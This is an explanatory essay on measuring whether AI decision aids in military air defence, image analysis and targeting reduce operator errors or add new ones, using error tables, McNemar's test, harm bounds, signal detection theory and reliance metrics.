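# Measuring whether an AI decision aid reduces errors in military operations and whether it adds new ones

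## Military decision aids and what counts as an error

A military decision aid is software that advises a person on a decision that the person still makes. It may label a radar track, draw a box round a vehicle in a satellite image, rank possible targets or write a plan. The operator, who uses the aid and makes or passes on the decision, can accept, change or reject the advice. Many military and policy documents call such an aid a "decision-support system". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military uses that include identifying friendly and enemy forces, routing troops, allocating supplies and ranking patients for medical care. It reports that most such systems are still in development but that armed forces have begun to field some. One is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help staff identify targets.

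In *Automation*, a report to NASA on aids for monitoring tasks like those of a pilot, Skitka warned that automated aids may create new types of error and new occasions for error, instead of reducing human mistakes as the people who introduce them usually hope. To find out which has happened, an evaluator needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer to each case, established independently of both the operator and the aid. The evaluator also needs the unaided baseline, which is the error rate of comparable operators who do the same task without the aid. A removed error is one that the operator would have made alone but does not make with the aid, and an added error is one that the operator makes with the aid but would not have made alone.

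### Three tasks

An air-defence crew sees an unknown aircraft on its radar and must decide whether it is friendly or hostile. The decision aid compares the aircraft's speed, height, course and radio signals with stored profiles and displays a label. The operator passes the label on or disputes it, and whoever has the authority to fire decides whether to do so. The ground truth is what the aircraft actually was. A simulator's designer sets this in advance, but after combat investigators have to reconstruct it, and they are more likely to try when something has gone badly wrong than when the crew got it right.

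An image analyst watches hours of drone video or looks through thousands of satellite pictures for targets such as mobile missile launchers. The aid marks candidates, and the analyst decides which to report. Because launchers are rare and there are many pictures, the frames the aid leaves unmarked matter as much as the ones it marks. The ground truth is whether a launcher was there. In an exercise, the organisers know where they parked the vehicles. For archive pictures, somebody has to label each one, and if the labellers had only the same blurred pictures as the analyst, or worked with the same aid, their labels are not independent of what the tester wants to measure.

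Planning is harder to score. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented case of software that proposes courses of action, which are plans for a military task. Analysts ask the software to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and lists each target with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage. A targeting analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs available platforms with munitions. Then word comes that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only what is already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against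 the added danger to civilians.

That choice cannot be scored against a known correct answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, borrow a distinction from the psychology of groups between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer within some agreed system such as arithmetic, and judgmental tasks, which do not. The aircraft was either friendly or hostile, even if nobody on the crew could prove it at the time. A plan has no correct answer of that kind, and its result in the field does not settle whether it was sound, because a sound plan can fail through bad luck. Experts therefore have to judge whether the available forces could carry it out and whether it would probably work, and they will not always agree.

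Some parts of a plan have right answers, such as whether a bridge can bear the weight of a tank. Fok and Weld's example of a maze shows the limits of checking such answers. If software draws a path out of a maze, anyone can follow it to confirm that a way out exists. But a single path does little to show which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a staff officer who reads a single proposed route can check that it is passable but cannot learn from it whether a better one exists.

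### Misses, false alarms and errors that involve the aid

Two basic terms, "miss" and "false alarm", describe how a decision differs from the ground truth, whether or not the operator used an aid. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher under camouflage netting. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, as when an analyst mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher.

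People using a decision aid can make omission errors or commission errors. In an omission error, the operator fails to notice or act because the aid gave no alert. For example, an analyst who has got used to looking only at the boxes the software draws misses a launcher in the open when the software draws no box in that frame. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when an air-defence system labels a returning friendly fighter as a hostile missile and the crew fires. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the US Army's Patriot missile system as its case of a commission error.

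Omission errors often coincide with misses, and commission errors with false alarms, but they are different categories. If the aid labels an enemy bomber as friendly and the crew lets it through, the result is a miss, but the crew has made a commission error because it acted on wrong advice. A tester who records only the type of error or only the outcome loses information about the other.

The word "because" in the definition of an omission error also matters, since people overlook things without any aid. A missed launcher in an unmarked frame is weak evidence of an omission error until the tester knows how often unaided analysts miss the same launcher. Commission errors have no unaided rate for comparison because, as Skitka points out, they are logically possible only where there is an aid. The wrong act itself can still happen without one, since crews without any software can also fire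 on their own aircraft. A commission error therefore need not be an added error, because the crew may have followed a false label on a track that it would have misread anyway.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies, so they can be identified only over many decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst may know that the software does badly at dusk and still accept nearly every box it draws then. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) trace both omission and commission errors to this bias when an aid is imperfect. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an aid's advice more than its accuracy warrants, such as when an air-defence officer sees one false track and from then on overrules a system whose record is better than the crew's. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin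 classify the USS *Vincennes* case, in which the ship's crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also argue that automation bias and aversion are not simply opposite ends of one scale. Strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but an operator without the bias may have no aversion either and use the aid well. That seems right for an operator's overall habit, but the same operator may show both tendencies with different kinds of advice. A nervous crew could accept every "hostile" label too readily and doubt every "friendly" one.

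### When a wrong decision is not evidence of bias

Suppose a radar operator has ten seconds to identify an aircraft, with no radio contact and no second sensor. The aid has been right in 99 of the last 100 cases, and the crew does much worse without it. The aid labels the aircraft "hostile", the operator passes the label on, and the aircraft turns out to be friendly. The operator has made a grave error, but does not seem to have relied on the aid more than its accuracy warranted.

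Much of the research on AI advice judges people's reliance on it by whether the advice turned out to be correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Fok and Weld call this scoring outcome-graded. They object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known, and that it can give opposite scores to cases that no one could have told apart. In their example, two loan applications have identical details and receive identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The same problem would arise with two radar tracks that match in speed, course and radio silence if only one turned out to be hostile.

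They prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which counts as appropriate if the person accepts advice when the aid is *expected* to do better than they would and rejects it otherwise. If someone is right 60% of the time and the aid 99.999% of the time, deferring to the aid is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The expectation can rest on the aid's past record alone or also on features of the case. An experienced photographer, for example, generally trusts the camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow. The expectation can also depend on the type of advice, if the operator knows that an aid seldom raises a false alarm but often leaves things out.

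Because the definition of automation bias refers to what accuracy warrants, it belongs with the strategy-graded view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* holds that users who accept everything from a highly accurate system are only complying with it, not relying on it appropriately, even if their results improve. On Fok and Weld's view, the same behaviour can be reasonable. Most of the dispute depends on what the users could have checked. Acceptance begins to look like bias if the operator ignored available contrary evidence, but if there was nothing to check, accepting the output was the best the operator could do.

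Definitions of a commission error differ on whether the operator must have been able to check the automation's directions. Skitka defines it as following an automated directive "at the expense of verifying it against other available information", or despite contrary indications. She told participants in her flight task that their gauges were always accurate but the aid was not always accurate, so anyone who followed a false message could have avoided the error by looking at the gauges. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita require only that a human follows incorrect directions from the automation. Their broader definition makes errors easier to count because the tester does not first have to determine what the operator could have known. However, the tester then has to record separately, for each commission error, whether the operator could have checked in the time available.

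Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people under time pressure can hardly verify a military aid's recommendations independently. If they are right, operators may be unable to avoid a fair share of commission errors in operations. Training crews to be more sceptical would not remove these errors and might lead crews to reject good advice. A more accurate aid, a second sensor or more time would be a better remedy. To find out whether avoidable or unavoidable errors are more common, testers can deliberately insert wrong outputs, called seeded errors, and vary whether operators have the means to catch them.

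### Three error rates

The aid alone, the operator alone and the operator using the aid each have an error rate, and none of these rates can substitute for another.

Developers usually know the error rate of the aid alone best, because measuring it takes only labelled cases and no operators. This rate does not show what operators will do with the output. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) provides for testing an AI model on its own and also requires evaluating it together with the human-machine team.

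The baseline is the operators' error rate without the aid. A low error rate with the aid has no clear meaning without this baseline, because the operators may have been that good already. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery and Blake sort images into a thousand classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their aid is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. With the aid, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. They would get almost the same score for reliance, since both use the aid about as well as anyone could, but Blake still makes two and a half times as many errors as Avery.

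The error rate of the operator working with the aid is the one that matters in the field, and its meaning depends on what it is compared with. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, a 2025 paper on reliance on language models, notes that some researchers don't measure over- and under-reliance and instead ask whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone. That comparison shows whether the aid helps, while comparing the pair with the aid alone shows whether the person contributes anything to accuracy. When the aid is much more accurate than the person, the pair can easily beat the unaided operator and still do worse than the aid alone, and Fok and Weld doubt that the human in such a pair provides meaningful oversight. They accept that law or high stakes may still call for human judgment. In that case, a pair that only matches the aid may be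 good enough.

A fair comparison requires all three rates to come from the same kind of cases, with misses and false alarms reported separately, because missing a bomber is not equivalent to shooting down a friendly pilot. Even then, a lower total can include errors that the operator would never have made alone. To find those errors, a tester has to follow individual decisions and record more than the final decision in each case. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) both point out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's own answer and the advice agree.

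### Demonstrations, experiments and operational tests

Evidence on decision aids comes from both demonstrations and experiments. According to *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guidance page from the US Defense Acquisition University, a demonstration determines whether a prototype can do what its developers built it to do, while experimentation uses prototypes to test hypotheses. A demonstration may therefore succeed without any unaided operators for comparison. Usage varies, though. A tutorial at I/ITSEC, a US conference on military training and simulation, lists "demonstration experiments" as one type of experiment.

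An experiment in the stricter sense changes one thing and compares the results. *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (Kass, 2008) gives the example of a unit that uses its old sensors on the first day of an exercise and new ones on the second. If the unit finds more targets on the second day, the new sensors may be the reason, or the operators may have improved with a day's practice. Control groups and random assignment can help rule out the second explanation. Kass adds that tight control tends to make the setting less like real operations, so no single experiment can be fully valid in every respect.

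In an operational test, an independent body examines a system with typical users under realistic conditions to inform the decision on whether to field it. DoD (2023) requires even the cybersecurity part of such a test to include representative users and an operationally representative environment. However, even a realistic test cannot show how many errors an aid removed if every crew has the aid, because there is no unaided performance to compare with.

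## Counting the errors an aid removes and the errors it adds

In an invented example, air-defence operators classify 1,000 radar tracks as friendly or hostile. A tester can somehow see both the answer an operator gives for each track with the decision aid and the answer the same operator would have given without it. Without the aid, the operators would get 120 tracks wrong. The aid removes 70 of those errors but adds 30 on tracks that the operators would have got right, so 80 errors remain.

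| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without the aid** | 850 | 30 (added) | 880 |
| **Wrong without the aid** | 70 (removed) | 50 | 120 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The aid removes 70 errors and adds 30, so operators make 40 fewer errors and the error rate falls from 12% to 8%. The 850 tracks that operators get right either way and the 50 they get wrong either way do not affect this difference.

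McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the 100 tracks on which the aid changed the result. If the aid made no overall difference, a changed result would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the tester would expect about 50 of each. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 1,600 / 100 = 16

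By chance alone, this figure exceeds 3.84 in about one test in twenty and reaches 16 in fewer than one in ten thousand. With 7 removed errors and 3 added ones, the proportions would be the same, but the figure would be only 1.6, which could easily occur by chance. The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions made by the same operator usually are not. A high figure is evidence only that removed errors outnumber added ones, not that 30 added errors are tolerable.

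Whether an aid reduces total harm depends on how harmful the added errors are compared with the original ones. If an aid removes 70 of 120 errors and adds 30 new ones, and every error does one unit of harm, the total falls from 120 to 80. If each added error does three times as much harm as an original one, the 50 remaining errors contribute 50 units and the 30 added ones contribute 90, so the total rises to 140. The total stays the same if an added error does 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much harm as an original one.

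Killing a friendly pilot does the same harm whether the crew misread the radar or believed a false label. One reason to still give added errors more weight than the crews' own is that the aid may change the mix of errors. The crews' own errors might mostly be letting hostile aircraft through at long range, where another battery gets a second chance, while the added ones are shooting down friendly aircraft. In that case it is clearer to weight misses and false alarms separately than to give added errors extra weight.

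There is also a moral reason to count the two kinds of error separately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, hold that it makes a major ethical difference whether software led a person into a mistake or the person could not have solved the case anyway. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, appeal to the medical principle of "first, do no harm". A commander might reject that principle in war and accept any aid that saves more people than it kills, but making that choice openly requires knowing both how many errors the aid removes and how many it adds.

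### Why two totals are not enough

A tester cannot see how the same operator would decide the same case both with and without the aid, so testers usually give the aid to some operators and withhold it from others. If they assign it at random, the difference between the two groups' error rates is a fair measure of the aid's net effect. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) builds a general method on this design. Researchers randomise whether the person sees the AI's recommendation, but the person always makes the final decision, so the method works even where the law forbids leaving the decision to software. The method also gives bounds on how well the software would have done alone.

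But comparing separate groups gives only the totals in the margins of the table. In all three cases below, the error rate is 12% without the aid and 8% with it.

| Removed | Added | Wrong either way | Errors with the aid | McNemar's figure | Cost if added errors count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 16 | 140 |
| 120 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 8 | 240 |

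With separate groups, the tester cannot calculate the last two columns or tell which row is true. The aid may have added no errors, or it may have removed every old error and added 80 new ones.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the limits for any treatment with a good and a bad outcome. Let *a* be the share of decisions that are right without the aid and *b* the share that are right with it. The added-error rate then lies between

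max(0, *a* − *b*) and min(*a*, 1 − *b*)

Here *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.92, so the rate of added errors lies between 0 and 8%. It cannot be higher than 8% because every added error is among the aided group's errors. It can be zero because the aided group made fewer errors than the unaided group. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits this simple version of the limits to Gadbury and colleagues (2004).

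Testing more operators makes the 12% and 8% figures more precise but does not narrow the range, because any added-error rate from 0 to 8% would still fit them. Kallus gives the example of a website where half the visitors click on a link under both the old and the new design. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the visitors to start clicking and the other half to stop. He concludes that a change with no average effect should not be called harmless.

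Sorting the decisions by features the tester knows beforehand does help. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 tracks are low, slow aircraft and 60 are hostile aircraft transmitting a stolen friendly code.

| Kind of track | Tracks | Wrong without the aid | Wrong with the aid | Fewest possible added errors | Most possible added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and slow | 300 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
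| Stolen friendly code | 60 | 55 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| All others | 640 | 55 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 20 | 55 |

On low, slow aircraft, errors rise from 10 to 30 with the aid, so the aid must have added at least 20. On tracks with a stolen code, unaided operators get only 5 right, so the aid can have added at most 5 errors there. The added-error rate now lies between 2% and 5.5%, even though no track was judged both with and without the aid. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows that splitting the cases into two groups is enough to reach either limit, provided it is the right split. Here, separating the low, slow tracks from the rest gives the lower limit of 20 added errors, and separating the stolen-code tracks gives the upper limit of 55.

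Kallus proves that sorting determines the exact rate only in extreme circumstances, such as when unaided operators get every track of one kind wrong and every track of another kind right. If the sorting is so fine that each group holds only a few decisions, the aided operators will do worse in some groups by chance, and a careless tester will count those chance differences as added errors.

### Getting two answers to one case

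To fill in the inner cells of the table, a tester needs an aided and an unaided answer to the same or nearly the same case, but every way of getting both answers changes the task.

The most common method is to have operators answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Kahn and colleagues used it with West Point cadets. Schemmer and colleagues favour it because it records each person's unaided answer, but they admit that it changes behaviour. Someone who has already worked through a case is mentally prepared for the advice, and earlier research found that deciding alone first can reduce over-reliance. People may also cling to their first answer and ignore good advice. Tests using this method may therefore undercount both the errors added and the errors removed on an air-defence console that shows the AI's label from the start.

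In 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the software's recommendation with the question, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy, false positives or false negatives. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed their data and found that people who predicted first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing which recommendations to follow. So similar error totals do not show that the order of prediction and recommendation is harmless.

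Some people also change their minds because they get a second look. Separating this from the effect of advice requires a control group that can revise its answers without advice. Kahn and colleagues did not let participants revise their answers in the trials without a recommendation.

In a crossover design, operators judge the same tracks twice, once with the aid and once without. Half start with the aid and half without, so practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Leaving some weeks between rounds and reordering the tracks makes it harder for operators to remember their earlier answers. In each aided case, the aid is on the screen from the start, as it would be in the field. But operators who begin with the aid may learn from it and then do better in the unaided round, which makes the baseline look better than it is. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*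 describes a hypothetical test in which the order doesn't vary, and 200 people judge 20 cases alone and then the same 20 with advice. Practice could then account for some of the gain, as in Kass's sensor example.

Inconsistent operators are a bigger problem. Their random changes of answer don't affect the expected net gain, but they inflate the counts of both added and removed errors. In the extreme case, an operator errs on 12% of tracks purely at random. If this operator judges 1,000 tracks twice without the aid, about 106 answers will go from right to wrong (0.88 × 0.12 × 1,000) and about 106 from wrong to right. A tester who didn't know the aid was off would report that it added 106 errors and removed 106. Real operators are more consistent, since hard tracks are hard on both days, but some of the changes in any crossover will still be random. Testers can estimate how many by having operators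 judge some of the tracks a second time without the aid.

Matched cases avoid the problem of memory because the tester pairs an aided answer with an unaided answer from a different operator of similar skill, or from the same operator on a closely similar track. A poor match makes the comparison less reliable. Even two equally good operators who make their errors at random will disagree about as often as one operator does on two days, and those disagreements will appear in the table as effects of the aid. Matching is useful for sorting tracks into kinds and calculating Kallus's limits, but I don't expect the number of pairs with different answers to be a reliable count of added errors.

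For one type of aid, testers can find some of the errors it would add before anyone fields it, using only operators' unaided answers. Straitouri and colleagues study systems that narrow the possible answers to a shortlist and require the user to choose from it. Suppose a console offers three aircraft types and the true type is not among them. An operator who would have recognised it is then bound to be wrong. The tester therefore counts the cases in which operators were right alone but the shortlist omits their answer. If the shortlists omit 25 of the 880 correct answers, the aid adds at least 25 errors.

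Treating 25 as the full count assumes that a shorter list containing the right answer never makes an individual operator do worse. Straitouri and colleagues call this assumption natural, but nobody can verify it, because it concerns what the same person would have done in the same circumstances with a different list. They also offer a weaker assumption that experiments can check, which is that operators *on average* do no worse with a shorter list that still contains the right answer. Under that assumption, 25 is the lower limit. The upper limit adds every case that operators got wrong alone and for which the shortlist includes the right answer. If the shortlist includes it in 100 of the 120 cases that operators got wrong alone, the upper limit is 125. Using human predictions from two earlier studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Designers who choose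 the length of the shortlist only to maximise accuracy may therefore accept added errors that a different length would have avoided.

A tester with enough operators can combine methods by splitting them into three groups. The first works as it would in the field, with the aid's label visible from the start. The second works without the aid. The third answers before seeing the label and can then revise. Comparing the first two groups gives the aid's net effect on errors, and the third group's revisions give an estimate of how many errors the aid removes and how many it adds. If the third group's final error rate differs much from the first group's, the order of answering has changed what operators do, and the third group's counts deserve less weight.

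### More hits without better judgment

An aid can also change the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose an image analyst working without an aid reports 80% of the real missile launchers (the hit rate) and wrongly reports one in 10% of the pictures that have none (the false-alarm rate). With an aid, the hit rate rises to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. The higher hit rate alone does not show that the analyst has become better at telling launchers from other vehicles, because the false-alarm rate rose too.

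Signal detection theory was developed partly for radar operators to answer such questions. It assumes that every picture gives the analyst a stronger or weaker impression that a launcher is present. Pictures with launchers give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap. The analyst reports a target whenever the impression passes some threshold, called the criterion. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

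d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.9) is 1.28, and z(0.1) is −1.28. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two sets of impressions, so a higher value means better discrimination. c is the position of the criterion, which is negative when the analyst readily says "target" and positive when the analyst is reluctant to.

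The table applies the formulas to the analyst and adds the errors in 1,000 pictures, of which 100 contain launchers.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Launchers missed | Empty pictures reported | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| With the aid | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 10 | 180 | 190 |

With the aid, the analyst is more willing to say "target" but distinguishes pictures with launchers from empty ones exactly as well as before. An order to report anything doubtful might have had the same effect as the aid. Because nine pictures in ten are empty, the error rate rises from 11% to 19%. If half the pictures held launchers, it would be 15% with or without the aid.

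The aid might still be worth using if missing one launcher is worse than raising nine false alarms, since the analyst finds 10 more launchers with it but makes 90 more false reports. That may well be true if a false alarm leads to a second look by a colleague, but it is very unlikely to be true if a false alarm leads to an air strike.

The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. A tester can check this by asking analysts how sure they are of each answer, then calculating hit and false-alarm rates at several levels of confidence. In a small test, an analyst may find all 20 launchers, giving a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case each to the hits and misses, and to the false alarms and correct rejections on the empty pictures.

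### Scoring how operators treat advice

The error table doesn't show what the aid advised. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 radar tracks, the aid labels 890 correctly. The operators' first answers match the aid's label on 810 tracks, of which 790 are right and 20 wrong, and differ from it on the other 190. The aid is right on 100 of those 190, and operators switch to its answer on 70, which removes 70 errors. The operators' first answers are right on the remaining 90, but operators switch to the aid's wrong answer on 30, which adds 30 errors.

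Schemmer and colleagues turn these counts into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Relative AI reliance = 70 / 100 = 70%

Relative self-reliance = 60 / 90 = 67%

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Simpler measures can mislead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists several, including the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. In the example it is 91%, but the operators had reached the same answer on their own on 810 of those 910 tracks, so the high figure doesn't show that they obey the aid almost blindly. The switch fraction, which counts only initial disagreements, is 100 out of 190, or 53%.

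In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from software. The software was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. For one group, they also highlighted the words that had influenced the software. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

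Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but I doubt it. Without highlights, people who disagreed with the software switched to its answer in 29.6% of cases when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they were apparently ignoring most advice of either kind. Treating these percentages as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.04, which is almost no discrimination. With highlights, d′ is about 0.23. This is not very surprising, since people do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, but it shows that neither ratio is very informative without the other.

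*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the software gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of data. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, as an evaluator might well do after seeing only the improvement in the combined reliance score.

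Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the aid is more accurate than both the person alone and the aid alone. Under their formula, people must keep a correct answer despite wrong advice more often than they reject correct advice. This condition holds in the radar example, where the counts are 60 and 30. However, the formula tests only whether the person with the aid beats the aid alone. The person with the aid also beats the unaided operator only if the aid removes more errors than it adds, as it does here by 70 to 30. The hotel experiment shows why both comparisons are necessary. After advice, the group without highlights was right 53.9% of the time, which was better than the software's 50% but worse than the 55.5% that participants achieved on their own.

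Ratios also don't show how often an error could have occurred. A relative self-reliance of 67% means 30 added errors if the aid contradicts a correct operator 90 times, but only 3 if it does so 9 times. A more accurate aid could therefore add fewer errors even if operators became worse at rejecting its wrong advice. Both ratios omit the 20 tracks on which the operator and the aid are both wrong, though in the field an aid that confirms an operator's mistake might discourage the crew from checking further.

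*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* rejects outcome-graded scoring, as Fok and Weld do, but adds another reason. In several experiments, people working with an aid did worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet researchers found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which outcome grading counts as over-reliance. The framework avoids this contradiction by separating how often people follow the aid from how well they choose when to follow it.

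The framework compares people with an ideal chooser who must pick either the operator's answer or the aid's in each case, and who knows how likely each is to be right given the available information. Suppose this chooser would accept the aid's answer on 125 of the 190 disputed tracks and be right on 95% of all tracks. The actual operators accept it on 100 and are right on 92%. An ideal chooser who could accept only 100, and picked the best 100, would be right on 94%. The operators therefore lose one percentage point by accepting advice too rarely (reliance loss, in the framework's terms) and two by accepting it on the wrong tracks (discrimination loss).

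The framework then divides both losses by the largest possible gain from combining operator and aid. The aid alone scores 89%, higher than the operators alone, and the ideal chooser scores 95%, so the largest possible gain is six points. The reliance loss is 1/6 of this gain, the discrimination loss is 2/6, and the operators achieve the remaining half.

This division can change how one would respond to the errors. In a 2021 study, Bansal and colleagues gave people software advice on law school admission test questions. They suspected that explaining the advice had failed to help because it made people rely on the software too much. The reanalysis found that people did accept the advice too often, but that this accounted for very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. If a radar crew showed the same pattern, telling them to be more sceptical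 would help little, while information about which tracks the aid gets wrong might help much more.

The framework has weaknesses, several of which its authors point out. The ideal chooser can only pick one of two answers, whereas a staff officer might combine two plans into a third. When every case is different, as with images or text, an ideal chooser fitted to the test data can in effect memorize the answers, which sets the standard too high. Grouping similar cases gives a more cautious standard, which can be too low. Discrimination loss also doesn't distinguish operators who misjudge the aid from operators who misjudge themselves. And because the method needs the operator's own answer as well as the final one, it still has the problems of asking for that answer first.

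Other decision theorists measure the value of the information itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. A better score on a standard test of the software raises the value of its signal alone, but an aid's value depends on the software's and the person's information together. Even a very accurate label may add little if it rests entirely on a transponder code that the operator can already read. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) similarly examines how much useful information in the person's decisions the software leaves unused, and how much of the software's the person leaves unused. These measures can show whether an aid is worth improving or explaining better. They cannot replace a count of errors,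 because they measure what an ideal user could gain, and real operators may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight.

### Rare targets and larger workloads

Test results can also mislead when targets are rarer in the field than in the test. Suppose that software marks 95% of the pictures that contain a launcher and 5% of those that don't, and that 1% of pictures contain one. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 have launchers and the software marks 95 of them. It also marks 495 of the 9,900 empty ones. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are real, or about 16%. In general, if *p* is the share of pictures with targets,

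share of alerts that are real = *p*H / [*p*H + (1 − *p*)F]

In an exercise where half the pictures contain launchers, 95% of the same software's alerts would be real. An analyst who learned to trust it there would be badly prepared for the field. An analyst in the field who dismisses most alerts after a quick look may seem averse to algorithms but is probably right to doubt them. Cutting false alarms would improve the software most. If it marked only 0.5% of the empty pictures, about two thirds of its alerts would be real.

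Rare targets also make the total error rate a poor score. By itself the software makes 500 errors in 10,000 pictures, 5 of them missed launchers. An analyst who always reported "nothing there" without looking would make only 100 errors, but all of them would be missed launchers. The pictures that the software leaves unmarked are very dull to check, because only 5 of the 9,410, or about one in 1,900, contain a launcher. It would take a very large test to measure how often analysts miss the launchers in them.

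Finally, an aid may lead a unit to make more decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, the Maven system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Suppose a targeting cell makes 100 decisions a day without an aid and gets 12% wrong, for 12 errors. With an aid, it makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 6% wrong, for 60 errors. The error rate halves, but the number of errors is five times as high. At a 6% error rate, the cell would make more errors than it did without the aid if it made more than 200 decisions a day.

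Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened to the other 900 cases. If they are pictures that nobody would have opened, every launcher in them would have been missed, and a fair baseline has to include those misses. If they are strikes that nobody would have ordered, each wrong one is an error that would not have happened without the aid, even though the crew may be more accurate on each decision. A tester therefore needs to report errors per day as well as per decision, and to count the cases the unit would have left alone.

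## What operators report and what their actions record

Counting the errors an aid removes and adds requires ground truth, which may come late or not at all. It is much easier to ask operators what they think of the aid or to record what they do with it at the console. Both kinds of evidence can help explain why an aid removes or adds errors. But an operator can like an aid, work calmly with it and accept nearly all its advice while making more errors than before.

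### What makes an aid useful to its operator

Suppose a crew takes 60 seconds to label an aircraft without an aid and 30 seconds with one, but later has to correct one in five of its aided labels. If the tester stops the clock at the first label, a crew that immediately accepts every label the aid suggests gets the best time. A fairer measure is the time to a sound decision, which runs until the crew has the right label in place. If the crew never gets the label right, the tester has to count the case as a failure, because leaving it out of the average would make a careless crew look fast.

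For aids that write plans or text, testers can also record how many suggestions people use without repair and how much effort they spend checking. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The researchers also labelled screen recordings in roughly ten-second steps and found that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A higher acceptance rate would not necessarily have been better, because an inattentive staff officer also leaves a bad plan unrepaired. Someone who has not used the aid therefore needs to judge whether the unrepaired plans were sound.

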